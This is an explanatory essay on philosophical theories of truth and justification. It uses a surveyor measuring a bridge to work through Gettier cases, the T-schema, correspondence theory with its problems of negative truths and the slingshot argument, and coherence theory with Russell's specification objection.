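# Truth and the limits of justification: correspondence, coherence and the Münchhausen trilemma

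## How does being true differ from being justified?

The theory of truth is the study of what it is for a statement or belief to be true. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, includes the study of justification, which is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. Philosophers have long disagreed about a central problem in each field. Some say truth is agreement with facts, while others say it is fit with other beliefs, or what works, or something that needs no definition. Philosophers also disagree about whether any belief can be fully justified, since every reason seems to need a reason of its own. This difficulty is called the Münchhausen trilemma.

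The two problems are easy to confuse, but a simple claim such as "The bridge is 312 metres long" (to the nearest metre) helps to distinguish them.

### A careful mistake and a lucky guess

Suppose a surveyor measures the bridge with a steel tape. She keeps the tape taut, measures three times and gets 312 metres each time. But the factory printed the scale slightly too small, so each "metre" on the tape is really 99 centimetres, and the bridge is just under 309 metres long. The tape looks normal, and its maker has a good reputation. The surveyor's belief is false, but most people would call it justified, because she took proper care and all her evidence supported it.

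Now suppose the bridge really is 312 metres long. A tourist glances at it and, for no reason, becomes convinced that it is 312 metres long. The tourist's belief is true but unjustified. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives a similar example, in which William firmly believes, on no particular basis, that a coin will land tails, and it does.

A belief can be justified without being true, and true without being justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, the philosopher Crispin Wright counts this among the platitudes that characterise truth. On the usual view, a claim can be true even if nobody could find out that it is. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it still landed heads, and a bridge that a flood carried off before anyone measured it still had a length. Philosophers who tie truth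 to what people could in principle verify would dispute the bridge example. They can still accept that a belief based on a faulty tape measure may be justified but false, since a second tape would expose the error.

Whether a belief is justified depends on whether the believer's evidence supports it, although the word "justified" can misleadingly suggest that somebody has produced an argument. Hardly anyone has ever defended the belief that five plus five is ten, but it is still justified. Having good reasons for a belief also differs from believing it for those reasons. Suppose the tourist had the engineer's drawings in a bag but settled on 312 because it was a lucky number. Epistemologists would say that the tourist has *propositional* justification (good enough reason to believe) but lacks *doxastic* justification (a properly formed belief).

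Not all philosophers agree that the surveyor's false belief is justified. Internalists, who think that justification depends only on what is in some sense internal to the believer, such as experiences and memories, can readily accept that it is. Process reliabilists hold instead that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, so their answer depends on how they describe the process. Measuring carefully with a steel tape is reliable, but measuring bridges with this particular tape is not. A reliabilist who dislikes the example can instead imagine a surveyor who misreads an accurate tape one day in a thousand. The belief formed on such a day is still justified but false.

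Neither truth nor justification is the same as knowledge. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gave counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose the surveyor measures a 309-metre bridge as 312 metres long, and that night contractors add three metres to the far end without telling her. The next morning, her belief that the bridge is 312 metres long is justified and, by accident, true. Almost all epistemologists deny that such beliefs are knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*. What else knowledge requires is disputed, and no proposed analysis has won wide acceptance.

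### What is it that is true?

When the surveyor gets a length right, the thing that is true could be the English sentence she writes, her belief (a state of mind), or what she believes. A French colleague who writes "Le pont mesure 312 mètres" says the same thing about the bridge in different words. Philosophers call what is said or believed a *proposition*, as distinct from the words or state of mind that express it. "Truthbearer" is the neutral term for anything that can be true or false, whether a sentence, belief or proposition.

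"Her belief" can mean the surveyor's state of believing, which began on a particular day and may end when she forgets the figure, or it can mean the content of that state. The state itself is probably true or false only because its content is. Logic gives another reason not to treat beliefs as the basic things that are true or false. The surveyor may accept that if the bridge is 312 metres long, the spare cable is too short, without yet having an opinion about either part of that claim. To explain how the truth of the whole claim depends on its parts, we have to call the parts true or false even if nobody believes them. Early defenders of propositions, including Bernard Bolzano and Gottlob Frege, made this point.

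In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, the logician Alfred Tarski (1944) complained that the meaning of "proposition" had never become quite clear, and for convenience he applied "true" to sentences instead. This makes truth relative to a language, because the same string of sounds could be true in one language and nonsense in another. For most purposes, the choice between sentences and propositions matters less than it seems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) points out, all the usual candidates for truthbearers are meaningful items that make some claim about what the world is like, so a bridge, which makes no claim, is not a truthbearer.

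### A pattern almost everyone accepts

Theories of truth disagree about a great deal, but nearly all of them accept the *T-schema*:

"p" is true if and only if p.

Replacing "p" with the example gives: "The bridge is 312 metres long" is true if and only if the bridge is 312 metres long. The quotation marks on the left form a name for the sentence, while the unquoted sentence on the right is about the bridge. The statement is easier to recognise as informative when the quoted sentence is in another language. A person could easily not know that "Le pont mesure 312 mètres" is true if and only if the bridge is 312 metres long.

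The schema also shows that truth and justification differ, because it fails in both directions if "justified" replaces "true". The surveyor was justified in believing that the bridge was 312 metres long when it was not, and the tourist had no justification for believing this when it was true.

Ordinary speakers seem to find the pattern more natural than the philosophical formulas. Tarski reported second-hand a questionnaire in which only 15 per cent agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90 per cent agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. He also stressed that the pattern commits people to very little. Both realists about the physical world and idealists, who hold that reality is in some way mental, can accept it.

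That makes the schema more a constraint on theories of truth than a theory itself. Tarski turned it into a formal test for definitions of truth. Deflationists claim that the T-schema, or something like it, says all there is to say about truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), their opponents accept the schema and deny only that it is exhaustive. The qualification "nearly all" is needed because some treatments of the liar paradox, which arises from sentences that assert their own falsity, allow that a few instances of the schema are false.

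### Saying what truth is and finding out what is true

The T-schema gives the condition under which a sentence about a bridge's length is true, but someone still has to measure the bridge to find out whether that condition is met. The same holds for fuller definitions of truth. In *Truth and Proof*, Tarski used the example "the three bisectors of every triangle meet in one point." A definition of truth implies only that this sentence is true if the bisectors always meet in one point and false if they do not, so we need geometry to find out whether they do.

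A *criterion of truth* is a test for telling whether something is true, whereas a definition of truth states what being true consists in. A definition has to be right about every truthbearer, including those that nobody will ever be able to check, but nobody has to be able to apply it. A criterion has to be usable, and it can be very useful even if it occasionally gives the wrong answer. For example, "two independent surveys agree to within a metre" is a good criterion for claims about a bridge's length. It would fail as a definition, because the bridge had its length before either survey and would keep it even if both surveyors made mistakes.

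Some philosophers of science have wanted to reject any definition that doesn't provide a test for what falls under it. Tarski replied that this policy would wipe out much of contemporary mathematics and badly damage theoretical physics, chemistry and biology, where the definitions of "atom" and "gene" provide no such test. This seems right, and it answers the common complaint that definitions of truth never tell anyone what to believe. It also means that a slogan like "truth is coherence" needs careful handling, because it could mean either that fitting with other beliefs is a good sign of truth or that truth consists in fitting with them. The second claim is much harder to establish.

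"Definition" is also ambiguous, because one can define a concept or a property. The concept of truth is what a person grasps when they understand the word "true". The property is whatever true truthbearers have in common, if they have anything in common. Jeremy Wyatt, in *Editorial Introduction to 'Truth'*, illustrates the difference with simultaneity. Many people think that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer. According to physics, it depends on the observer's motion, but someone can have a good grasp of the everyday concept without suspecting this. Most correspondence theorists, who hold that truth is a relation to reality, say that they are describing the property, and would not claim that "true" *means* "corresponds with a fact".

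The concept still limits what a theory of the property can look like. William Alston, whose work is Wyatt's starting point, used fish as a comparison. Biologists may reject some everyday judgements about which animals are fish, but an account that left out most of the animals people call fish would be an account of something else. Likewise, a theory of truth must count as true much of what people ordinarily count as true. Alston's principle does not specify how much, and Wyatt allows that in borderline cases there may be no fact about whether a theory describes truth or proposes a replacement for it.

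### Support, certainty and fallibilism

Reasons support a belief in two main ways. Support is *deductive* when the truth of the reasons would guarantee the truth of the conclusion. If a bridge's main span is 200 metres long, and its only other parts are two side spans of 56 metres each, then the bridge must be 312 metres long. Tarski describes the rules of formal proof similarly, saying that any sentence they allow one to derive directly from true sentences must also be true. This guarantee applies only to the step from premises to conclusion, and the premises themselves may be false.

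Deduction can pass on justification too, even when the starting belief is false. Gettier assumed that someone who is justified in believing one thing, and who correctly deduces another from it, is justified in believing the other. By that principle, the surveyor with the bad tape may justifiably but wrongly conclude that two such bridges end to end would stretch 624 metres. When a deduction relies on several premises, its conclusion can also be less certain than any one of them. If each of three span measurements has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent.

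Support is *probabilistic* when the reasons make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. Say the surveyor starts out giving 312 metres a 5 per cent chance. Her tape, she thinks, reads 312 nine times in ten when that is the length, and one time in fifty when it is not. After a reading of 312, the probability that the bridge is 312 metres long is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70.

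One reading has raised her confidence from 5 per cent to 70. It would be odd to say that she should now believe it outright, because outright belief, in the sense that matters for knowledge, is closer to having settled the question than to thinking the answer likely. More readings would help up to a point, but she can't discover that the tape is wrong by repeating the measurement with the same tape.

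Whether further evidence could make her certain depends on what "certain" means. Sometimes it means only "sure", and the tourist was certain in that sense from the start. In the more demanding sense, a belief is certain only when the grounds for it rule out error, which measurements never do. Mathematics used to look safer, but as Tarski notes, mathematicians realised early on that intuition is far from infallible, and they developed the axiomatic method largely to rely on it less.

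*Fallibilism* is the view that a belief can be justified, or even known, without being certain. Gettier assumed the part about justification when he started from the premise that a person can be justified in believing something false. If justification required grounds that rule out error, the surveyor would lack it even on the days when her tape was perfect, because her evidence about the tape is no better on those days than it was on the day it was faulty. Nearly every belief about bridges would be unjustified for the same reason.

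Fallibilism is a view about our grounds for belief, and it does not make truth a matter of degree. If a surveyor is 70 per cent confident that a bridge is 312 metres long, that claim is still either true or false.

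## Is a statement true because it corresponds to a fact?

The correspondence theory of truth is the view that a truthbearer is true when it stands in the right relation to reality, usually to a fact. Historians often trace it to Aristotle, who held that a person speaks truly by saying that something is so when it is so, or that it is not so when it is not. Because this formula barely mentions a relation, some philosophers read it as an early form of deflationism instead. Philoponus, an early commentator on Aristotle, compared truth to the fit of a shoe, which belongs to neither the shoe nor the foot alone. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas described the relation more explicitly than Aristotle had, writing that truth is the "equation of thing and intellect", so a judgement is true when it conforms to external reality.

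Facts became central to the correspondence theory only in the early twentieth century, when G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell used them to defend realism against the idealists of their day. Russell wrote in 1912 that a belief is true if some fact corresponds to it and false if none does. Few earlier writers had argued for the theory. Descartes, for example, thought the notion of truth so clear that nobody could be ignorant of it. Correspondence is still the most popular theory of truth among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2009 survey of 99 leading departments in which 50.8 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards correspondence and 24.8 per cent accepted or leaned towards deflationism.

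### Two definitions and the problem of falsehood

Correspondence theorists usually choose between two definitions:

1. A truthbearer is true if and only if it corresponds to some fact, and false if and only if it corresponds to no fact.
2. A truthbearer is true if and only if it corresponds to a state of affairs that obtains, and false if and only if it corresponds to a state of affairs that does not obtain.

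A state of affairs is a way things might be, such as the bridge's being 312 metres long. It obtains if things are that way, and a fact is a state of affairs that obtains. The definitions therefore agree on what makes a belief true but differ on what makes one false. Suppose the surveyor believes that the bridge is 312 metres long when it is 309. On the fact definition, her belief is false because no fact matches it. On the state-of-affairs definition, it is false because the state of affairs that matches it does not obtain.

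This difference bears on a puzzle that troubled Plato. Some Sophists argued that false judgement is impossible, because to judge falsely is to judge what is not, and what is not isn't there to be judged. The state-of-affairs definition gives the surveyor's false belief something to be about. It also avoids implying, as the fact definition does, that the bridge itself is false because bridges don't correspond to facts. A defender of the fact definition can restrict it to truthbearers, but if "truthbearer" just means "thing that is true or false", the definition is circular. The state-of-affairs definition, however, requires reality to include ways things are not, such as snow's being green, which many philosophers find extravagant.

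Neither definition explains what "corresponds to" means. Richard Kirkham, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth, correspondence theory of* (1998), treats the phrase as a placeholder for some more familiar relation, which could be "is a belief that" for a belief and "says that" for a sentence. Kirkham also points out that the theory does not require the state of affairs to obtain independently of minds. Most supporters of the theory have been realists, but it does not commit anyone to realism, since the idealist J. M. E. McTaggart also held a correspondence theory.

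### Matching a sentence to a fact part by part

Many correspondence theorists want to say more about how a sentence gets paired with one fact and not another. Their usual answer is that sentences and facts both have parts, and that the parts of a true sentence match the parts of a fact in the same arrangement. Take "The bridge is longer than the tunnel", and suppose that the bridge is 312 metres long and the tunnel 250:

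- "The bridge" refers to a particular bridge.
- "The tunnel" refers to a particular tunnel.
- "Is longer than" stands for a relation that one thing can bear to another.
- The order of the words shows which of the two is supposed to be the longer.

"The bridge is longer than the tunnel" is true because the bridge stands in the relation "longer than" to the tunnel. "The tunnel is longer than the bridge" has the same parts in a different order, and no fact has that arrangement. A fact must therefore be more than a collection of its parts, because the bridge, the tunnel and the relation all exist whichever sentence is true.

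Structural match helps answer the objection that sentences resemble only other sentences. "The bridge is longer than the tunnel" can resemble the fact in structure, as a seating plan resembles a dinner party. Another objection is that correspondence is mysterious because it would have to reach across space and time to distant stars and dead Romans. If correspondence is built up from the reference of words, this is the general puzzle of how words can be about anything. The puzzle is hard, but critics of the correspondence theory face it too, because they also use words to talk about distant and past things.

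The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin accepted that true statements correspond to facts but denied that they must share the structure of those facts. He thought this requirement projected the structure of language onto the world. On his account, conventions link a whole statement to a state of affairs without matching their parts. It is hard to see how that could work for a language with endlessly many sentences. Someone who understands "The bridge is longer than the tunnel" and knows what a canal is can understand "The canal is longer than the bridge" without learning a new convention.

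### Negative, disjunctive and general truths

Strict structural match is much less attractive for sentences that contain logical words. If "The tunnel is not flooded" matched a fact part for part, something in the world would have to match "not". "The bridge is longer than the tunnel or the tunnel is flooded" would need something to match "or", and since the tunnel is dry, nothing would match the second half of the sentence. Joshua Rasmussen, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth, correspondence theory of* (2018), gives the example "There are no hobbits", which is true, although it's unclear how a truth about what isn't real could correspond to something real.

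Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed a repair called *logical atomism*. They applied the correspondence definition only to elementary statements, which contain no logical words, and left the rest to rules:

- "Not p" is true if and only if "p" is false.
- "p and q" is true if and only if "p" is true and "q" is true.
- "p or q" is true if and only if at least one of "p" and "q" is true.

If "The bridge is longer than the tunnel" and "The tunnel is flooded" are elementary statements, and only the first corresponds to a fact, then the rules of logic make "The bridge is longer than the tunnel or the tunnel is flooded" true. They also make "The bridge is longer than the tunnel and the tunnel is not flooded" true. Nothing in the world has to correspond to "or" or "not". Atomists must give up the claim that every truth corresponds to a fact, but they can still explain every truth by logic and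 by which elementary statements correspond to facts.

Atomists have never settled which statements are elementary, and their rules don't cover every statement. "If the flood had been a metre higher, the bridge would have collapsed" may well be true, while "If the flood had been a metre lower, the bridge would have collapsed" is presumably false. Both parts of each conditional are false, so the truth of these conditionals can't depend only on whether their parts are true.

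General truths raise a different problem. Wittgenstein apparently wanted to treat "Every bridge in the county is longer than the tunnel" as a long "and" statement with one part for each bridge. Suppose the bridges are A, B and C. If the county also had a fourth bridge, shorter than the tunnel, it would still be true that A, B and C are each longer than the tunnel, but the general statement would be false. Adding "and those are all the bridges" fixes this, but that addition is itself a general truth. Russell rejected Wittgenstein's analysis and accepted general facts, as did the Australian philosopher David Armstrong many years later.

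Negative truths are the most notorious problem case for the correspondence theory. By the atomists' rule, "The tunnel is not flooded" is true because no fact corresponds to "The tunnel is flooded", so nothing in the world seems to make it true. Citing the tunnel's being dry doesn't help, because being dry is just not being wet. Russell reluctantly accepted negative facts. Armstrong appealed to a "totality fact", the fact that the positive facts are all the positive facts there are. If that totality includes no flooding in the tunnel, the tunnel isn't flooded.

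The central principle of *truthmaker theory*, that every truth has something that makes it true, underlies this dispute. Truthmakers can be facts, objects or events, and they need not match truths one to one. The bridge's being 312 metres long makes it true that the bridge is longer than 300 metres and that it is longer than 200. Any bridge in the county makes it true that the county has a bridge. This is more flexible than structural match, but it doesn't define truth, since "makes true" already contains the word "true". An atomist can also reject the principle for negative truths. The rule for "not" already explains why "The tunnel is not flooded" is true, and it is not obvious why the sentence should also need a truthmaker.

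### Are there enough facts, and are they real?

Some critics object to facts of every kind. P. F. Strawson and W. V. Quine thought that facts merely reflect true sentences. In Quine's phrase, they are "projected from true sentences for the sake of correspondence". A person can point to a bridge or paint it, but can pick out a fact about its length only with a clause like "that the bridge is longer than the tunnel". If facts are only projections of true sentences, saying that a sentence corresponds to a fact doesn't explain why it is true.

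Defenders reply that objects alone can't replace facts. The bridge could exist without being red, so its existence isn't enough to make "The bridge is red" true. Adding the colour red doesn't help, because red could exist on a postbox while the bridge was green. The statement's truth requires the bridge's *being* red, which is a fact. People also seem to perceive facts, since seeing that the bridge is longer than the tunnel is different from seeing the bridge and the tunnel. The critics are right that we use sentences to specify facts, but this doesn't show that facts are shadows of sentences, just as using numerals to specify temperatures doesn't show that temperatures are shadows of numerals.

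Correspondence theorists who distrust facts can explain truth without them. They can say that "The bridge is red" is true when the object that "the bridge" refers to satisfies the predicate "is red". They can use Tarski's definition of truth to extend this account to more complicated sentences, though philosophers dispute whether his definition is itself a correspondence theory.

A narrower objection is that some truths have no facts to correspond to. "The contractor acted wrongly" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers" both seem true, but no inspection of the physical world will turn up wrongness or a prime number. There are several replies:

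- *Non-cognitivists* say that moral claims are really commands or expressions of feeling, so they are neither true nor false.
- *Error theorists* say that all the claims in the disputed area are false.
- *Reductionists* say that the claims correspond to facts of a more ordinary kind, such as facts about social behaviour.
- Others stand firm and accept moral or mathematical facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers think ordinary arguments refute non-cognitivism. One such argument is "Anyone who knowingly uses bad steel acts wrongly. The contractor knowingly used bad steel. So the contractor acted wrongly." This looks valid, but it is hard to explain why it is valid if two of its three sentences can't be true. An error theorist about mathematics has to say that "there are infinitely many primes" is false, at least when read literally. The most natural reply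 seems to be that mathematical statements do correspond to facts, but this requires an account of what those facts are and how people learn about them. Pluralists instead hold that truth consists in correspondence for some subjects and in something else for others.

### Do all truths correspond to one Big Fact?

In 1969 Donald Davidson argued that if true sentences correspond to facts at all, they all correspond to the same one. To say that a particular sentence corresponds to a fact would then be to say only that it is true. Philosophers call this kind of argument a slingshot.

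The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Slingshot Argument* works for any two truths. Take "The bridge is longer than the tunnel" and "Snow is white", and put two peculiar sentences between them:

1. The bridge is longer than the tunnel.
2. The thing that is Socrates, and is such that the bridge is longer than the tunnel, is the thing that is Socrates.
3. The thing that is Socrates, and is such that snow is white, is the thing that is Socrates.
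4. Snow is white.

If the bridge is longer than the tunnel, the description at the start of sentence 2 picks out Socrates, and sentence 2 is true. If the bridge isn't longer, nothing fits the description, and sentence 2 is false. Sentences 1 and 2 are therefore logically equivalent, at least on the usual logical treatment of names and descriptions. Sentences 3 and 4 are equivalent for the same reason.

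Davidson needs two premises about substitution. The *equivalence premise* is that logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same fact. The *description premise* is that replacing a description in a sentence with another description of the same thing doesn't change which fact the sentence corresponds to. By the equivalence premise, sentences 1 and 2 correspond to the same fact. The long descriptions in sentences 2 and 3 both pick out Socrates, so by the description premise these sentences also correspond to the same fact. The equivalence premise then applies to 3 and 4, so the truth about the bridge and the truth about snow correspond to the same fact. The argument assumes nothing about these two sentences except that they are true, so every truth corresponds to one Big Fact.

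A correspondence theorist can reject either premise of the argument. Anyone who believes in structural match has a reason to reject the equivalence premise, because sentence 2 mentions Socrates, who is not part of the fact that the bridge is longer than the tunnel. John Searle, among others, rejects it. Rejecting it makes facts very fine-grained, since two distinct facts may then exist in all the same possible circumstances. Barry Taylor keeps the premise but uses a stricter notion of logical equivalence, on which sentences 1 and 2 are not equivalent.

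The description premise is doubtful if, as Russell thought, descriptions don't work like names. Suppose Socrates is John's favourite philosopher. "The thing that is Socrates is Socrates" is trivial, whereas "John's favourite philosopher is Socrates" is partly about John's tastes, so the two sentences don't seem to correspond to the same fact. Atomists can stop the argument earlier, by denying that complicated sentences like 2 and 3 correspond to facts.

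In *Facing Facts* (2001), Stephen Neale turned the slingshot arguments into rigorous proofs. He found that they establish less than Davidson wanted and don't discredit facts, but they do show that a correspondence theorist can't accept both premises. Anyone who believes in many separate facts needs to explain when two sentences describe the same one.

### Can anyone compare a belief with a bare fact?

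Perhaps the most influential objection to the correspondence theory is about knowledge. A surveyor who doubts that a bridge is 312 metres long can measure it again or look at the engineer's drawings, but each check only gives her another belief, such as that the tape reads 312. She can't compare a belief directly with the fact, without relying on any of her other beliefs or perceptions. Objectors argue that if truth were correspondence, she would have to make this comparison to know anything about the bridge. Since nobody can make it, the correspondence theory would make knowledge impossible. People do know things, so objectors conclude that truth must be something else.

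Otto Neurath gave an uncompromising version of this objection. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics. In *Sociology and Physicalism* (1931) he wrote that we compare statements with other statements, never with experiences or with the world. He called a new statement correct if it fits into the whole body of statements that scientists already accept. If it doesn't fit, they can reject it or, much more reluctantly, revise the body of statements until it does.

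Some of Neurath's colleagues hoped to exempt "protocol sentences", which record what an observer perceived at a particular time, from revision. Neurath imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand Kalon records that at 3:16 he perceived nothing in the room except a table, and with his right hand that he perceived nothing except a bird. Scientists can't accept both records, so they may have to reject even a report of someone's own observation. An observer's notes from yesterday have no special authority either, because he has to read and interpret them just as he would a stranger's. Neurath pictured a sorting machine that rings a bell whenever a new record contradicts what is already in the system. Somebody must then replace the record or rebuild the machine.

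Carl Hempel defended these ideas in 1935, and said that the Circle had moved from a correspondence theory to "a restrained coherence theory". Moritz Schlick, the Circle's leading figure, thought this absurd. Lewis (1991) recounts in *Hidden Agendas* that Schlick insisted he could check what his guidebook said about a cathedral's spires by standing in front of the cathedral. A follower of Neurath could answer that looking at the cathedral only gives Schlick another statement, such as "There are two spires", to compare with the one in the guidebook. This reply is fair, since a sight can't contradict a guidebook until somebody takes it to show something. But the cathedral led Schlick to accept this statement, and if it had had three spires, he would have counted three.

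In *Truth and Confirmation*, Rudolf Carnap accommodated both sides by describing scientific testing as two steps. An observer first confronts a statement with observation, for example by seeing a key on the desk and accepting "There is a key on my desk". The observer then checks the statement against others already accepted. The second step mainly weeds out conflicts, and without the first there would be no confirmation. Carnap preferred "confrontation" to "comparison" because he thought that people who talk of comparing statements with reality are tempted to imagine a reality whose nature is fixed independently of the language they use to describe it.

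Carnap also distinguished truth from knowledge of truth. Neurath and others wanted to abandon the ordinary notion of truth because nobody can be absolutely certain that a statement about physical things is true. Carnap replied that nobody can be absolutely certain that a substance is alcohol either, so by the same reasoning chemists would have to give up the word "alcohol".

The wider objection rests on a similar mistake. It assumes that if truth is correspondence, the surveyor can know that her belief is true only by knowing that it corresponds to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares truth to water. Water is H₂O, but people knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and even a chemist can tell that a glass contains water by tasting it. Similarly, the surveyor can find out that her belief is true by using a tape measure, without inspecting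 the relation between the belief and the bridge.

In his edition of Hempel's *Selected Philosophical Essays*, Richard Jeffrey concludes that Hempel and Neurath confused the definition of truth with a criterion of confirmation. Their argument does show that correspondence is a poor criterion of truth. Telling a surveyor to check whether her belief corresponds to the facts doesn't help her if she is already measuring as carefully as she can.

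The impossibility of stepping outside one's beliefs supports a conclusion about what truth *is* only with the further premise that nothing can be true unless people could find out that it is. There may be good arguments for this premise, but that impossibility is not a reason to accept it. There may have been a table in the room even if nobody ever works out which of Kalon's records to discard. Redefining truth wouldn't make it easier to detect, either. If truth meant fitting with the rest of one's beliefs, the surveyor would have to check her figure for the bridge against everything else she believes, which would take much longer than measuring the bridge.

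## Is a statement true because it fits with other beliefs?

The coherence theory of truth is the view that a proposition is true when it coheres with a specified set of propositions. Neurath and Hempel adopted a similar view because they thought nobody could compare a belief with a bare fact. According to most accounts, British idealists had reached it earlier, for different reasons.

A correspondence theorist thinks that the bridge makes "The bridge is 312 metres long" true. A coherence theorist thinks that other propositions make it true, perhaps ones about surveys, drawings and the width of the gorge. Nothing definite follows from this view until the theorist says what coherence is and which other propositions count.

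### Filling in the blanks

In its weakest form, coherence is just consistency: a proposition coheres with a set if it contradicts nothing in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* attributes this idea to some early versions of the theory and explains why it fails. Suppose the bridge's first coat of paint wore away long ago, nobody recorded its colour, and nothing in the specified set settles what it was. "The first coat was green all over" is consistent with the set, and so is "The first coat was red all over". If consistency were enough for truth, both would be true, although they contradict each other. The same problem arises for any question the set leaves open.

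Entailment is a stronger relation. On this version, a proposition coheres with the set if the set's members together imply it, either by strict logic or in some looser sense. A consistent set can't entail both that the coat was green all over and that it was red all over. But every proposition entails itself, so if strict entailment is enough, every member of the set is true, and what counts as true depends heavily on which set the theorist picks. Another candidate, attributed in the encyclopedia to the idealist F. H. Bradley, is mutual explanatory support. Beliefs about the gorge, the bridge and the bill for steel might cohere because they help to explain one another.

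Coherence theorists generally choose a specified set made up of propositions that somebody believes or would believe. James Young, one of the theory's few recent defenders, proposes the largest consistent set that actual people currently believe. Hilary Putnam's 1981 version uses what people with our limited minds would believe at some limit of inquiry. Some idealists seem to have meant the beliefs of an omniscient being.

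Realists about truth accept *bivalence*, the principle that every proposition is either true or false, and *transcendence*, the principle that a proposition may be true even though nobody can know it. A coherence theory can keep bivalence, and the idea that some truths are beyond human reach, if it defines truth as coherence with the beliefs of an omniscient being, who knows the colour of every coat of paint there has ever been. But the theory then explains very little, because all we know about this being's beliefs is that it believes whatever is true. If the theory uses only human beliefs, it must give up bivalence, because neither "The first coat was green" nor "The first coat was not green" coheres with them. It must also give up transcendence, since people can supposedly find out what coheres with their own beliefs.

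### Idealism and error

Idealists had a metaphysical reason for tying truth to coherence. If reality is something like a collection of beliefs, a belief can't be true by matching something that isn't a belief. In *The Nature of Truth* (1906), Harold Joachim held that truth in the full sense belongs only to a "significant whole", all of whose parts involve one another. On this view, truth comes in degrees, and human knowledge never reaches the highest. Even "2 + 2 = 4" is only partly true when taken alone, because it is cut off from everything else that gives it its meaning.

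Russell (1910), in *Philosophical Essays*, replied that if no partial truth is quite true, then it isn't quite true that no partial truth is quite true. He also thought that Joachim had lost the ordinary distinction between getting something right and getting it wrong, because Joachim defined error as claiming unqualified truth for what is only partly true. By that standard, Russell wrote, a person who feels sure that Bishop Stubbs, a highly respectable Anglican, used to wear gaiters is in error. A philosopher who says that the bishop "was hanged for murder", while remembering that all such statements are only partly true, is not. A jury deciding whether somebody committed a murder gets no help from this, because either verdict is right if the jurors remember the theory and wrong if they forget it.

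Few philosophers now accept idealism, so few now reach the coherence theory this way.

### From the test of truth to its nature

In a 1939 book, the American philosopher Brand Blanshard started from how people tell truth from falsehood. Nobody can go back and observe a past event, so he thought we test a belief about it by how much of the rest of our picture of the world we would have to abandon if we rejected it. Stern (2004), in *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, describes how Blanshard extended this test even to beliefs that look self-evident. An ordinary person asked why two and two make four may say that it's obvious, but if pressed, he will point out that if the answer were five, no other number or sum could stay the same.

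The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the argument that Blanshard built on this roughly as follows:

1. Coherence with a set of beliefs is the test of truth.
2. If truth were correspondence to objective facts, coherence would not be a test of it, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match the facts.
3. So truth is not correspondence.

Nicholas Rescher objected in 1973 that the argument needs coherence to be an *infallible* test. A smoke alarm is a good test for fire even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off, but that doesn't mean fire consists in the sounding of alarms. If coherence is a good but fallible test, coherent beliefs will sometimes be false, as a correspondence theorist would expect. Russell himself called coherence an important test of truth once people know enough truths to apply it.

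Blanshard makes a subtler argument in the passage that Stern quotes. He admits that even if coherence is the test of truth, it doesn't directly follow that truth consists in coherence. But anyone who accepts coherence as the test, he says, must apply it everywhere, including to theories of truth, and combining a coherence test with a correspondence theory turns out to be incoherent. The epistemologist Laurence BonJour objected that this begs the question against a sceptic, who doubts the test itself. Stern thinks BonJour mistook the argument's target. On Stern's reading, Blanshard assumed that coherence is a reliable test, as anyone not arguing with a sceptic may, and asked which theory of truth best explains its reliability.

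The coherence theory isn't the only way to explain why true beliefs fit together. If the world is coherent, true descriptions of it will be coherent too, and a belief that doesn't fit with the rest is probably false. According to Stern, Blanshard eventually came to think it enough that reality forms a coherent system, which left him with something very like a correspondence theory.

### Was Jane Austen hanged for murder?

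Russell's best-known objection is that too many sets of propositions are coherent. Philosophers now call it the *specification objection*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it with two propositions:

- Jane Austen was hanged for murder.
- Jane Austen died in her bed.

The first proposition coheres with some set of propositions, which might include ones about a trial, a body and a family cover-up. The second coheres with what biographers believe. Nobody thinks that the first is true, but a coherence theorist seems to have no grounds for preferring the second. Saying that the biographers' set matches the facts would mean giving up the theory. Russell's own example was Bishop Stubbs, and he remarked that a system of false propositions might be as coherent as the truth, "as in a good novel".

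Specifying the largest coherent set, the simplest, or the one that best fits the evidence doesn't help, since two sets could tie on any of these counts. Bradley gave a cleverer reply in 1909. He argued that if we accept one imagined claim, we must also accept its opposite, and the two cancel out, whereas perceptions don't cancel out because nobody can produce contrary ones at will. This explains well why sensible people don't believe that the bishop was hanged. But it relies on perceptions arriving whether or not anybody wants them, which concerns where beliefs come from and not how they fit together. *Against Truth as Coherence* (1997) reports the philosopher Ralph Walker's useful distinction between pure theories, which use coherence alone, and mixed ones, which usually add a privileged class of statements. Anyone who privileges reports of perception has a mixed theory and must explain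 why those reports deserve special status without mentioning the facts they report.

A purer answer is that the specified set must be one that people believe. Nobody believes the set that the hanging fits with, so the coherence theorist can call the hanging false without contradiction. This meets the objection as Russell put it, because he was not entitled to assume that *any* coherent set would do.

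The coherence theorist's answer depends on its being true that people believe the biographers' set, S, and Walker then asked what makes that true. The theorist could reply that people also believe that they believe S, but the same question arises about this further belief, and so on without end. It doesn't help that "People believe S" coheres with some set or other, because a novelist can easily add "and everyone believes this" to the story of the hanging. The only way to stop the regress seems to be to say that people believe S as a matter of objective fact, but then at least one proposition is true because of a fact.

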